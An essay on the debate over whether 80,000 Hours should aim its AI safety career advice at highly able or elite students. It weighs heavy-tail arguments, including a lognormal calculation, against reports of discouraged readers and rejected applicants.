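# Should AI safety career advice target elite students? The dispute over 80,000 Hours

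## 80,000 Hours and the readers it says it writes for

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Its name is the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Since 2011 it has published articles and later a podcast, built a job board, and offered one-on-one calls with an adviser. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, and who hold many of their debates on a website called the EA Forum. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of respondents to the movement's 2024 survey named the organization as important for their getting involved, more than named anything else.

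The organisation has ranked risks from artificial intelligence as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and it has steered many readers towards AI safety, the technical, policy and supporting work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours' guide to that career, estimates that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022. When a field is this small, an adviser whose website gets millions of visits a year can have a real influence on who joins.

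80,000 Hours uses the term "skill bottleneck" for a specific skill whose shortage holds back work on a problem. Its "priority paths" were the careers it most wanted suitable readers to enter, such as AI safety research and AI policy. A "plan change" is a career decision that it credits partly to its own advice. In its annual review for 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) rated each plan change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 according to how much extra good it expected to result. Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety might be rated 10, and becoming an AI strategy researcher at a leading institute 100. That year the staff decided to aim for plan changes rated 100.

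The dispute is about whom AI safety career advice should address. Critics, including some whose views appear in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer*, argue that 80,000 Hours discourages most of its readers by writing for the unusually able, and so shrinks the pool of people AI safety can draw on. Defenders reply that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total, so a small organisation does best to look for those few. In practice that tends to mean elite selection, which is choosing whom to reach, advise or hire by signs of unusual ability or prestige, such as a place at a top-ranked university.

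### Talented graduates

In its early years, 80,000 Hours planned to advise especially talented graduates in their twenties first, and eventually all graduates. It borrowed this approach from start-ups, which usually do better by winning over a small market first, and planned to keep the restriction for a year or two. The staff conceded that the restriction made effective altruism look more elitist and saw no easy way to avoid this.

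The year or two became several. In its 2018 review, published in May 2019, 80,000 Hours described its work as aimed especially at "talented graduates aged 20-35". A long appendix to the review gives the range as 20 to 40. The difference is probably due to loose drafting rather than a change of policy, since 80,000 Hours wrote most of the appendix in the same month as the review, December 2018, and warned that it had checked the appendix less carefully.

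According to the appendix, the staff most wanted to reach people between 25 and 35 who already had relevant experience, and they complained that much of their online advice was pitched at undergraduates. They planned to shift further toward the older group in 2019 because they thought younger people could rarely make a change worth 100 points. They called the applicants they most wanted to advise "tier 1". These were roughly the top fifth of those who applied for a call, judged by their chance of entering a priority path, their focus on social impact, and how much an adviser could help them. A typical one had studied a quantitative subject at a top-20 university and become interested in AI safety through the website. Another might be a doctor wondering whether to move into public health.

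80,000 Hours knew by then that some readers found all this demoralising. It regretted the harm but was fairly confident that focusing on the narrower audience would have more impact over the coming years, and it thought it lacked the staff to serve a broad audience as well. In *Advice on how to read our advice*, Benjamin Todd (2019) cautioned that the advice was primarily for ambitious, high-achieving people.

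Todd, the founder, gave the fullest account of its intended readers in April 2020, writing on the EA Forum for 80,000 Hours. He said more than half of its effort went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had roughly a 5% or better chance of succeeding in a priority path. About 30% went to other work on its priority problems, which included AI, pandemics and nuclear security, or on problems that might later be added to them. The remaining 20% went to a wider range of jobs and causes. Advising was its scarcest service. Each person took three or four hours of staff time, and the organisation expected to advise 200 to 300 people that year. It was speaking to only about 20% of applicants.

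Five per cent is a lower bar than the word "elite" suggests. Nineteen in twenty of the people who only just cleared it would fail to get in, so the organisation was deliberately writing for many people whom employers would turn down. Todd answered the worry that the real audience was graduates of the world's best 20 universities by saying that AI policy included junior government posts, which plenty of people reach from elsewhere, and that about half the staff at EA organisations had not been to a top-20 university. That figure also gives the worry some support, since it implies that about half had.

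He then listed the people whom he hoped other groups would serve:

- those interested in global health, factory farming and other nearer-term causes;
- those who wanted advice in another language, or about non-English-speaking countries;
- people over 35, and especially over 40;
- people under 20, and especially under 18;
- people who wanted to donate or campaign part-time without much changing their careers;
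- people with a worthwhile career change open to them that lay outside the priority paths and anything close to them.

The audience would widen as the team grew, he wrote, above all by age.

### Ability, age and problem

That list includes several grounds for leaving somebody out, and critics often fail to distinguish them. A person may fall outside the audience because of her ability (she is unlikely to get the job), her career stage (she is 50) or her choice of problem (she would rather work on malaria). These exclusions need different remedies. A 50-year-old civil servant needs advice for people in mid-career, which can be written without lowering any standard. A malaria researcher may be as able as anyone in AI safety.

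Much of the anger under Todd's post was about the choice of problem, not the level of talent expected. A commenter called weeatquince recalled someone who "pretended to be super interested in AI" to get career coaching. Todd replied that covering a broader range of causes would make the community more inclusive, but would mean spending effort on areas he thought had far lower expected impact. He preferred that advice on global poverty come from people who prioritised it.

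Readers had come to think 80,000 Hours was more narrowly focused on AI than it was. In early 2020, a staff member informally polled several people deeply involved in effective altruism. They thought the organisation valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as highly as its staff did. 80,000 Hours describes this as a failure of communication in *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors.

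### How good a safety researcher has to be

80,000 Hours did narrow its advice by ability, most sharply for technical AI safety research. In early 2018 its staff consulted some key people in the field, who thought that anyone pursuing this path should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. In its own career review, 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten. It admitted that it was still unsure which was right, and that people it had advised in 2017 were following an older recommendation. It was not confident enough in the new one to tell them to switch, and took some comfort that graduate study in machine learning also prepares people for AI policy and engineering. 80,000 Hours attributed a fall in the number of plan changes into technical research to the higher bar.

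The difference between three programmes and ten could decide whether an undergraduate with good but not outstanding grades tries at all. Both the experts and the organisation were guessing.

An older version of the guide, the *AI safety researcher career review*, gives a doctorate in machine learning "at a good school" as the usual first step, with an exception for people who preferred engineering to research. The present guide, *AI safety technical research*, is considerably more open. It still mentions the top-ten programme, but now as a sign that someone is on track to become a research lead, the person who proposes projects and manages a team. It says that a strong software engineer could apply immediately for jobs contributing to experimental research, even without a background in machine learning, and that a very strong mathematician or theoretical computer scientist is probably suited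 to theoretical work. Many of the jobs need no doctorate, although the vast majority of research leads have one.

The guide also includes tests from employers that readers can try at home. Google DeepMind's safety team was probably interested in interviewing anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to hear from people who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, in a few weeks. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit doing theoretical work, was open to people with no research background.

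These tests are hard, and 80,000 Hours still warns that the jobs can be very difficult to get, partly because the field is short of managers. But a programmer from an obscure university can pass the tests, and she can check privately whether she does. A standard based on which doctoral programme would admit her depends much more on where she has already studied or worked.

People can work on AI risk without meeting the bar for research. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, last updated in September 2026, lists nine AI careers, including computer security, hardware, advocacy and grantmaking.

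### A narrower subject and a wider public

80,000 Hours had once called people heavily involved in effective altruism its "key target audience". By 2023, it was aiming at a broader group. In the *FAQ on the relationship between 80,000 Hours and the effective altruism community*, a member of its leadership team estimated the website's target audience at about 100,000 people, some ten times the size of the movement, and said most of them had little or no connection with it. The FAQ argued that newcomers had more to gain because people already in the movement could get help elsewhere. The newsletter had 300,000 subscribers at the time, three times the target audience, so many subscribers must have been outside that audience.

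In March 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that there was little time to influence it. Old articles on other subjects would stay up but be less prominent, new ones would mostly stop, and the job board would set a higher standard for jobs unrelated to AI. The announcement set no new requirements for readers' age or talent. A reader named Rocky objected that people were losing a trusted adviser on many causes and that a sister organisation with another name should have taken on the AGI work. The staff replied that a separate site was still possible, but that they were deciding how to use the people and website they already had.

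The team grew as Todd had hoped in 2020, from about 15 staff and contractors that year to 37 in 2024, while annual costs rose from $3.15 million to $10.4 million. The audience narrowed in one respect but widened in another, as the organisation's statement of its purpose no longer includes age limits. 80,000 Hours still describes the people it wants to help as "talented", though the rest of the wording has changed, and it now offers to help them into careers on the most pressing problems.

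Advising has become harder to get. 80,000 Hours received 909 applications in 2020 and held 284 calls, or nearly one for every three applications. In 2024 it received 9,444 and held 1,317, about one for every seven. It has since raised its bar for accepting applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and begun to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. The shift to AGI is probably not the only reason advising is harder to get, since 80,000 Hours also blames a shortage of advisers. It also cut its spending on advertisements in 2025, after an analysis suggested that they were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough.

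The book, by contrast, is meant for a mainstream readership. Penguin Random House published *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* in the United States on 26 May 2026 and in Britain two days later. It is Todd's revision of a career guide that he self-published in 2016, according to the Publishers Weekly review *80,000 Hours*. Before publication, 80,000 Hours said that over 95% of college graduates had never heard of it and that it wanted a much bigger, mainstream readership. The self-published version had found about 60,000 readers, and Penguin was hoping for about 200,000 within two years. The book favours no single cause and discusses AI where it affects career choice. Penguin markets it, on the web page *80,000 Hours*, to anybody who wants "a fulfilling, AI-proof career", and it became a *Sunday Times* bestseller. The book is the closest the organisation has come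 to its original aim of advising all graduates. In November 2026, Rob Wiblin (2026) also appealed to the general public in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*.

### "The top 1%"

80,000 Hours appears never to have said that it writes for the top 1%, though people who argue about it sometimes say that it does. The phrase comes from the debate, in which readers have had to guess how select the intended audience is. On the EA Forum, lexande, a Cambridge graduate working as a programmer at Google, compared the organisation's apparent expectations with the careers of university friends, few of whom seemed to meet them. From this, lexande concluded that the audience had to be more select than the top half of Oxford and Cambridge, but said it was impossible to tell whether that meant the top tenth or "literally like ten people in the whole world", and that it would be nice if someone specified it.

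The 5% threshold of 2020 was a partial answer, but it describes a person's odds of entering a career, not their rank among graduates. The only ranking in the organisation's own definitions is the "tier 1" label, which covered the top fifth of people who had already asked for a call.

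## The case for concentrating on a few highly able people

80,000 Hours gave its main defence of a narrow audience in late 2018, after lexande complained on the EA Forum that its advice was a poor fit for most of the people the movement sent to it. Todd probably wrote the organisation's reply in the comments, since another reader there thanked "Ben" for a follow-up answer.

80,000 Hours thought the complaint reflected two different visions of its purpose. One was a broad "social impact career advice" service that a large share of graduates could use. It would cover a wide range of work, say more about how to get a job and find out what you are good at, and help many people do somewhat more good. The other was a narrow service that would look for the worst skill bottlenecks in the most pressing problems and try to fill them. It would draw more on effective altruism's newest ideas and probably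 involve fewer people. 80,000 Hours thought the narrow service would have more impact.

80,000 Hours gave several reasons for concentrating on a few highly able people. The problems it ranked highest seemed to be held back mainly by the lack of a small number of people in key roles. A few career plan changes in crucial areas looked easier to achieve and track than a much larger number of small ones. Nobody else was offering this narrow service, whereas general career advice was plentiful. With so few staff, improving the website for either this group or a general audience would make it worse for the other.

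80,000 Hours thought other people could be useful too. It expected a wider range of people to get into its priority paths than lexande supposed. It also thought that a relevant government job often did more good than earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and that earning to give did more good than most jobs usually associated with social impact. Asked about a programmer earning $200,000 who started donating $60,000 a year, it said this would be roughly a plan change rated 10, and among its top 150 of all time, if 80,000 Hours was the main cause and the money went to a fund for the long-term future.

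### Key roles

The argument from key roles holds however ability is spread across the population. If a field badly needs three people who understand both chip manufacturing and export law, finding them is very valuable. In an April 2020 post, Todd described 80,000 Hours' aim as doing the most it could to fill such gaps.

Michelle Hutchinson, who worked on the advising team, applied the same idea when a reader asked her *How do you decide who to advise?* She looked for people likely to fill the gaps that the team thought most crucial, meaning people with specific experience or talents, though she added that these could be fairly general. She also looked for people she could help most, who tended to have no in-person contact with effective altruism, since those who did had probably heard much of the advice already. The first criterion supports selecting on experience at least as much as on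 brilliance, and a degree from a top-ranked university is weak evidence that someone meets either criterion.

### How unequal people's output is

The heavy-tail argument, by contrast, depends on how much people differ in what they achieve. The most careful attempt within the movement to check this is *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021). Max Daniel, the lead author, did most of his work on it at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. They called it a shallow review of literature from economics, organisational psychology, the study of expert performance, the statistical study of science, and physics.

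Daniel and Todd found that the top 1% of performers account for from 4% to over 80% of the total in fields where output looks heavy-tailed, such as scientific citations, income, media sales and the value of start-ups. Among companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the top 0.5% made up more than two-thirds of the market value. The top 1% of bestselling authors stayed on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author on the list. Output is far more equal in simpler jobs such as cooking or delivering mail, where a large meta-analysis estimated that the top 1% produce 3% to 3.7% of the total. It found a wider spread among lawyers and doctors, but did not report enough to calculate the top 1%'s share.

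In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary for the 80,000 Hours website, Todd explained that a heavy tail tends to appear when output has no ceiling and costs little to copy, when the work is complex and people do it with little supervision, or when success attracts more success. A heavy tail can also arise when a task has many steps that must all go right. For example, a hypothetical researcher who gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will finish the whole task 36% of the time, about three times as often as a colleague who gets each step right 90% of the time and finishes 12% of the time.

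AI safety research seems to fit this description fairly well. The problems are hard, researchers choose much of their own work, and anyone can use a good idea once it is published. Running a research organisation's payroll fits it much less well, though the field also needs people to do that.

The authors had not fully checked their spreadsheets, and their work left them slightly less confident that very heavy tails are common in predicted performance, as opposed to past results. Todd wrote that people often fail to appreciate differences in performance but also often oversell them. He pointed out that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability were not, because researchers tend to cite what others have already cited.

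The larger difficulty is inferring impact from output. One commenter asked Daniel and Todd whether it was worth paying 1,000 more for a scientist with 1,000 more citations. If a funder backed the second-best person instead, the work might be nearly as good, and the best person might end up using it. Another commenter noted that the world would have lost little if Usain Bolt had run 100 metres 0.2 seconds slower, though Bolt himself would have lost a lot. In AI safety, too, it matters whether a researcher is five days or five years ahead of the next person. Daniel accepted the point but thought that ordinary measures would sometimes exaggerate how unequal impact was and sometimes understate it, for example when early work helps to build a whole field.

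### An illustration with perfect knowledge

A simple calculation shows how much turns on the size of the tail. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are not estimates for AI safety. Suppose that impact is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each person's impact follows a bell curve. Let σ be the standard deviation of that curve, so that a larger σ means greater inequality. The share of all impact that comes from the top 1% of people is then

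share = 1 − Φ(2.326 − σ)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve lying below x. The number 2.326 is the cut-off with 1% of people above it. When we count impact instead of heads, the people with more impact weigh more, and this shifts the whole curve up by σ while the cut-off stays put. More of the curve therefore lies beyond the cut-off. If σ is zero, everybody has the same impact and the formula gives 1%, as it should.

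| σ | Share from the top 1% | Share from the top 10% | Person at the 99th percentile, compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 22% | 3 times |
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 10 times |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 105 times |

The first row is close to what the meta-analysis found for simple jobs. σ would have to be a little over 3 to match the founders funded by Y Combinator, about 1% of whom hold 80% of the equity. All of these distributions are lognormal and mathematicians would call them heavy-tailed, so that label reveals very little about how much the top 1% contributes. A commenter on the study made the same complaint. He said people in effective altruism tended to reason that abilities multiply, that the result must be lognormal, and that the top 1% must therefore matter enormously. But when he multiplied two traits that each varied about as much as IQ scores, the top 1% produced just 1.6%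 of the total.

Suppose an adviser knows who the top 1% are (whether anyone can know this in advance is a separate question) and her help raises a person's impact by 10%. Advising only the top 1% adds 0.9% to the total impact if σ is 1, and 3.7% if σ is 2. Advice that reached everybody would add as much if it raised each person's impact by 0.9% or 3.7%, respectively. The heavy tail is therefore a very good reason to ration one-on-one calls, because each takes hours of staff time and not everyone can have one. It is a weaker reason to narrow an article's audience, because an article takes about as much work to write whether a thousand people read it or a million. Justifying a narrower article also requires the argument that a single article cannot suit both audiences.

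The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the ablest people gain from advice in proportion to what they would have achieved anyway. When lexande cited 80,000 Hours' ratings of plan changes as a sign of how unequal people's impact was, Todd replied that the ratings measured the difference the organisation had made. Much of the spread, he said, reflected how strongly it had influenced each person. On that measure, an excellent researcher who would have gone into AI safety anyway would score very low.

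### One small team

In 2018, 80,000 Hours had only the equivalent of two full-time staff working on content, one of them mostly on the podcast, and hundreds of pages of old material to keep up to date. It had also heard the opposite complaint to lexande's from people well placed to enter its priority paths, who said that the advice was too simplistic and that they had stopped reading.

Several people in the 2018 thread suggested a sister organisation for everyone else. 80,000 Hours said it had considered this, but a second organisation would take up one of its key managers, would probably appeal less to its donors, and would make it hard to tell people which of the two to use. It had written about less competitive careers, including allied health, web design and executive search, but the articles took a long time to write and got little attention, and as far as the staff knew, nobody had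 changed plans because of them. One commenter fairly objected that this tested the idea on 80,000 Hours' existing readers, while a broader service would aim to attract different ones.

80,000 Hours argued that the greatest waste came from people not thinking about which problem to work on or what that problem lacked, and that others could supply information about how to get particular jobs. lexande replied that most career advice was terrible because it was out of date, relied too much on the stories of people who had succeeded, and came from advisers with little reason to care whether it worked. lexande argued that an altruistic adviser would have better incentives, at least with people who had pledged part of their income to charity, because those people would give more if they earned more.

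80,000 Hours agreed that existing advice usually seemed quite bad, and said this was one reason it was founded. That is a large concession, since the poor quality of that advice is no reason to avoid the subject. The organisation's remaining argument was that other people could write decent general advice, while hardly anyone else was going to work out which problems were short of which skills. lexande accepted that this focus was reasonable for 80,000 Hours and hoped somebody else would take on the broader job.

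For that to happen, other groups had to know that nobody was doing the work. 80,000 Hours later listed its failure to make this clear among its mistakes. Its annual reviews had explained what it could cover, but many people in effective altruism still assumed that it would provide all of the movement's career advice. It thought that stating its limits more prominently might have led other groups to fill the gaps sooner. Todd's April 2020 post did state them, but the organisation had been slow to publish it.

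### A few large changes

A 2019 follow-up weakened the claim that large plan changes are easy to get and track. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without the organisation. Some credited 80,000 Hours with a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

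80,000 Hours said the most important mistake it found that year was being too ready to believe that it had redirected somebody's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism and might have changed course anyway. Five plan changes that it had rated at 100 or more failed its new standard. It had also not properly counted the skills and experience people would have gained in the meantime when it had only sped up a change that was coming anyway. Its estimates of opportunity cost were confused in a way that probably made it look more cost-effective than it was. Fixing the system took about one full-time worker's effort over 2019.

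The argument still holds if the large changes were overrated by a factor of two. A change rated 100 but really worth 50 is still worth 50 changes rated 1, provided that the small changes are rated correctly. Those ratings may be inflated too, and Cotra checked only the large ones. That check was possible because there were few enough of these people to question individually, which no one could have done for thousands of readers who had each become slightly more useful. Large changes are therefore easier to check, but they turned out to be harder to cause than 80,000 Hours had thought. Being easy to check also does not make a change more valuable, and the organisation itself worried that its new system still missed a substantial part of its impact and could lead it to set the wrong priorities.

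### Defenders outside the organisation

In November 2023 Stan Pinsent asked on the EA Forum why effective altruism would want the top 1% instead of the top 10%, or the top 0.1% instead of the top 1%. He admitted he was collecting the best arguments for elitism so that he could criticise it. The philosopher Richard Chappell answered that it depended on how much more the best people achieved than the merely good. In many fields, he expected the world's top expert to have "vastly more impact" than ten people at the 90th percentile.

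The lognormal illustration shows that this requires a large σ. If σ is 2, a person who ranks first in 10,000 has about 13 times the impact of ten people at the 90th percentile combined. If σ is 1, the one person and the ten have nearly equal impact, and if σ is 0.5, the ten have about three times the impact of the one. Pinsent doubted that most jobs in effective altruism were of the extreme kind. For researchers, grantmakers and operations staff, he did not think it made sense to pay 25% above the going rate and have a team 25% smaller. (On a fixed budget, the team would shrink by only 20%.) Chappell thought that for research, the answer depends on the problem. Some problems can be solved by enough people doing competent normal work, while others need a rare insight that most researchers will never have. He thought philosophy was clearly the second kind, with median research worth very little,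 and he presumed that funders thought the same of AI safety.

Another respondent to Pinsent had once shared his doubts, but lost them while running a large organisation. Extra staff meant more hierarchy and more garbled communication, and weak colleagues lowered everyone's standards. Some tasks also cannot be divided among people, just as 100,000 ordinary sprinters cannot together outrun Usain Bolt. These are good reasons to keep an organisation small. They are weaker reasons to limit the size of a whole field, whose members work in many separate organisations, and very weak reasons to limit a readership.

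A psychologist who had taught effective altruism to about 80 students at a large American state university guessed that three to five of them could compete for the movement's research jobs or do its public outreach well. He took this as support for being selective about intelligence. But he also thought there might be more very bright students at the University of Texas or Michigan than at Harvard or Columbia, because the state universities are much bigger, and he wanted the movement to look for people there.

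Two writers who weighed up elitism on the EA Forum in 2022 came closer to defending prestige itself. They argued that senior posts need leadership and specialised competence, which are both more common among people from top universities and companies. They said such people are also more likely to have the financial security to give the movement their time. They suggested that a prestigious programme may attract better candidates, but became less sure of this in the comments, where they also said that elitism in entry-level hiring was basically pointless and probably harmful. They were discussing hiring and funding, where some people have to be turned away, which is not true of a website.

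One person whom 80,000 Hours interviewed anonymously in 2020 wanted it to have a large marketing budget and ten full-time staff, each organising ten of the most influential American campuses. The staff would write for student newspapers, hand out leaflets and give talks, with help from volunteers working 10 to 15 hours a week. The interviewee wanted to reach future politicians and philanthropists, so that anyone who ended up on a yacht with a billionaire would know what to say. This argument for focusing on elite universities depends on the power their graduates will have, and it would hold even if they were no cleverer than anyone else. The plan also aimed to reach whole campuses, far more people than 80,000 Hours could advise one by one.

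Another contributor to the same series said it "would be valid" for an organisation to be even narrower, giving up almost all of its public work and just connecting elite people with the best jobs. The contributor objected that 80,000 Hours instead published its advice for everyone to read.

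## The case against: discouraged readers and a smaller pool

Published advice can discourage people whom private advice would never reach. A recruiter who telephones a hundred outstanding people does no harm to anyone she doesn't call. If she publishes her advice instead, people she didn't have in mind will read it, and some will conclude that they have nothing to offer. The need to ration jobs, grants and advisers' time does not answer this complaint. 80,000 Hours' calls can also discourage people, since it invites its readers to apply and most applications do not lead to a call.

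### Discouraged readers

In late 2018, lexande reported in *Towards Better EA Career Advice* that many friends usually came away from the 80,000 Hours website feeling "demoralized, alienated, and hopeless". lexande urged people to think twice before sending newcomers there.

One commenter thought the advice suited roughly the "top half of Oxford", and said that everyone the commenter knew below that level in the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism, had failed to get a high-impact job. In reply, lexande guessed that the audience was even narrower, citing university friends with similarly middling results in mathematics who had struggled to find any work that wasn't menial. None of those still in touch with lexande earned $200,000 a year. This evidence is thin, since salaries are a poor guide to who can get a government post, and 80,000 Hours replied that it knew lots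 of people without such academic backgrounds who were succeeding in government and operations. Still, someone with lexande's record had read the site and decided that it was for other people.

80,000 Hours said it deeply regretted demoralising people and wished it knew how to describe very competitive jobs without doing so. It had also heard from plenty of readers who had become more ambitious or found more satisfying careers.

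Another commenter blamed the way people reached the site. Local EA groups sent newcomers there early on, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which advises those groups, told their leaders to emphasise it heavily. Because these newcomers had not yet been filtered, most were poor candidates for the priority paths, and the commenter was not surprised that "a huge fraction" left demoralised. 80,000 Hours replied that several reports and some intuitive reasons were not enough to show that the fraction was huge, and that the overall effect on motivation was hard to know. It was right, but its own reports of motivated readers don't establish the overall effect either.

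In February 2020 80,000 Hours published similar complaints in its anonymous interviews. One contributor knew many fairly competent people who donated a lot and took part in online discussions, but thought the advice was for people "vastly more impressive than they are". This made them sad, and those without strong ties to the movement could drift away. Another contributor complained of the impression that there were "like 10 legitimate career paths" when there were dozens. A third wanted to be able to recommend the site to people who cared about global poverty or animals without worrying that it would demoralise them. These accounts are second-hand and mostly about acquaintances, but they probably weren't driven by the contributors' own disappointment, because 80,000 Hours had chosen these people for their impressive careers.

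Some years later, a graduate of less prestigious schools wrote on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours' advising service and a grantmaking fund had both turned them down. The writer didn't blame either one, but felt inadequate beside the people at a 2022 EA conference and suspected that fewer than 0.001% of people were suited to the kind of job 80,000 Hours listed. Several people replied that this was far too pessimistic. One linked to operations jobs in AI safety and animal welfare that needed good, hard-working generalists, and another, who had attended an elite university, said most people there were quite normal. The writer may have misjudged the jobs, but even a mistaken belief about one's chances can keep a person from applying.

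### Whom a page is for

lexande's post complained that pages "almost never explicitly specify their intended audience". Somebody with far less money, experience or connections than the author had in mind could therefore follow good advice to a bad result. The career reviews rated each path's "ease of competition" from 1 to 5 without explaining what a score meant. The career guide told readers to build broad, flexible skills because their most useful years would probably be their 40s, while a passage deep in the 2017 annual report recommended narrow skills for the problems that mattered most now. A career quiz told lexande to join the British civil service, whatever the answers, without asking whether the reader was British.

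80,000 Hours apologised for the contradiction and added a note to the guide. It said the ratings only summarised longer discussions of what each job required. The quiz, which it had last reviewed in 2016, was gone by 2020.

In April 2019, commenting on another post, lexande still found 80,000 Hours "strangely reluctant" to say what abilities, connections and savings it assumed its readers had. The post's writer, who was about to join the organisation's staff, had explained that 80,000 Hours' newer articles for mid-career readers might be discouraging younger ones. lexande asked why those articles did not say whom they were for. lexande argued that turning away people the advice would help was a mistake, but so was failing to warn off people it would harm, and that 80,000 Hours made the second mistake too often. lexande also thought 80,000 Hours had a duty not to leave trusting readers worse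 off, even if leaving them worse off would produce more good overall. A defender who cares only about total impact can reject that duty, but would still have to count the harm to those readers.

Todd's April 2020 post finally described the audience in some detail. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, raised a separate problem with labels in a comment on Emily Marais's *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. (In AI safety, a generalist usually means someone whose skills lie outside research and policy.) He wrote that advertising for a "highly skilled generalist" mostly tests how confident the applicant is. A web page addressed to exceptional people would have the same defect, putting off able but modest readers and keeping overconfident ones. West thought it ideal to name something applicants should be able to do, but he often found it hard to devise a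 test that was objective enough.

The incoming staff member thought part of the trouble was that readers of the site imagined one big list of all careers, ranked by impact, and judged themselves by how high they could get on it. The staff member, who admitted to having often thought this way too, suggested that each reader instead list the options actually open to her and aim for the best of those. This is good advice, but the idea of a big list came partly from 80,000 Hours, which had published rankings of careers.

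### Backup plans

Because the recommended careers were competitive, lexande expected the vast majority of people who followed the advice to end up in their backup plan. Yet the site had almost no concrete advice on how to choose one. 80,000 Hours pointed to its planning tool, which prompted readers for a Plan B (a less competitive option) and a Plan Z (a way to recover if a lot went wrong).

lexande had tried the tool and answered many of its questions with "I don't know, that's why I'm asking you". Its examples of a Plan Z were moving back in with parents and working at last summer's deli, living on savings on a friend's sofa, or private tutoring. Many people lack such parents or savings, and the deli might not hire them. 80,000 Hours replied that its career reviews often suggested a Plan B, that a Plan Z depended on personal circumstances, and that existing advice often covered it. It was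 sceptical that people in effective altruism most needed help getting a job at a deli, and suspected that the real problem was one of tone or implied comparisons.

lexande had the better of this exchange. A cautious person is more likely to attempt a long shot if failure would leave her with a decent career, so advice about fallbacks may increase the number of able people who try for the priority paths. 80,000 Hours had relied on similar reasoning itself when it took comfort in the other careers open to its machine learning students.

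80,000 Hours also told lexande that if other people wrote good general advice, it would probably link to their work. One commenter worried that its prominence might discourage potential rivals. At least one other career-advice organisation, Probably Good, has appeared since then. An EA Forum user referred the graduate who felt inadequate to it, suggesting that some of its career paths might be more accessible.

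### Rejected applicants

Some people were discouraged only after they had taken the advice. In February 2019 a pseudonymous applicant described a year of failed job-hunting in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The applicant had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. Applying for 20 positions took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours on one research programme, and produced no offer. The positions involved work on the long-term future, movement building and grantmaking, so the experience is weak evidence about AI safety alone.

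The applicant had heard that the movement badly needed talent and, after 20 applications, imagined it adding, "we meant capable people. Not you. You suck." The post acknowledged that nobody had literally said this. The practical complaint was that the applicant would have chosen applications more carefully and looked elsewhere sooner if they had known the odds.

On its list of mistakes, 80,000 Hours accepted some of the blame for such misunderstandings. It said it had talked about "talent gaps" when it meant shortages of specific skills, and had not made clear enough that there were high-impact jobs outside EA organisations. It later added many of these jobs to its job board. A smaller mistake involved a web form for would-be China specialists. About 200 people filled it in, and some probably thought they had applied for the main advising service and been ignored. 80,000 Hours said this might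 have hurt their morale and discouraged some from getting involved in effective altruism.

People trying to enter AI safety were making much the same complaint in 2026. In May, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, held an online panel on the field's need for generalists. *On revolutionary love in AI safety*, an essay by a student organiser at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the frustration in the chat. Many attendees had just been rejected from a new residency for generalists, and they wanted to know how recruiters could be so selective when they were so short of talent. The panellists explained how to stand out from other applicants but did not answer the question.

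The organiser also mentions a friend who spent more than two hours applying to the university club's introductory course, was turned down, and lost interest in AI safety. The organiser's sister, a medical student, applied for a call with 80,000 Hours, was rejected and "never touch[ed] the movement again". The organiser had probably faced more rejections than either of them but kept going thanks to encouragement from senior members of the club. Three cases cannot show that encouragement made the difference, but they suggest that a person's first rejection, before she knows anybody in the field, may do more damage than later ones.

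*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, posted on the EA Forum in 2026, analysed rejection letters from 20 organisations and later added more, including 80,000 Hours' own. Many organisations sent everyone the same letter, whether they had barely missed a place or had no chance. Almost half the letters recommended BlueDot, and many recommended 80,000 Hours. The post warned that applicants who have already taken the courses can feel stuck at the start. It listed 80,000 Hours' advising among the steps with "no gate", although most applicants do not get a call. It proposed better letters and praised one training programme that had seven versions for different kinds of applicant. It gave no figures for how many people leave the field after a rejection.

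More encouragement might lead to more disappointment. A comment on the UCLA essay warned that outreach was bringing people in faster than the field could give them useful work, and that some insiders already compared it to pyramid selling. A commenter on *Struggling to Transition into an EA-Aligned Job* traced the problem to the movement's belief in heavy tails, which led it to urge many talented people to apply and then reject most of them. The same commenter thought it very reasonable for employers to prefer people with a track record.

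### Money and class

One of the anonymous contributors in 2020 thought 80,000 Hours was not well designed for people from poor backgrounds, a big group that "no one is talking to". When somebody later asked on the EA Forum about working-class readers, 80,000 Hours staff replied that most of their advice was for people who had a degree or planned to get one, because they thought they could help those people most. They accepted that they might be unintentionally alienating working-class readers.

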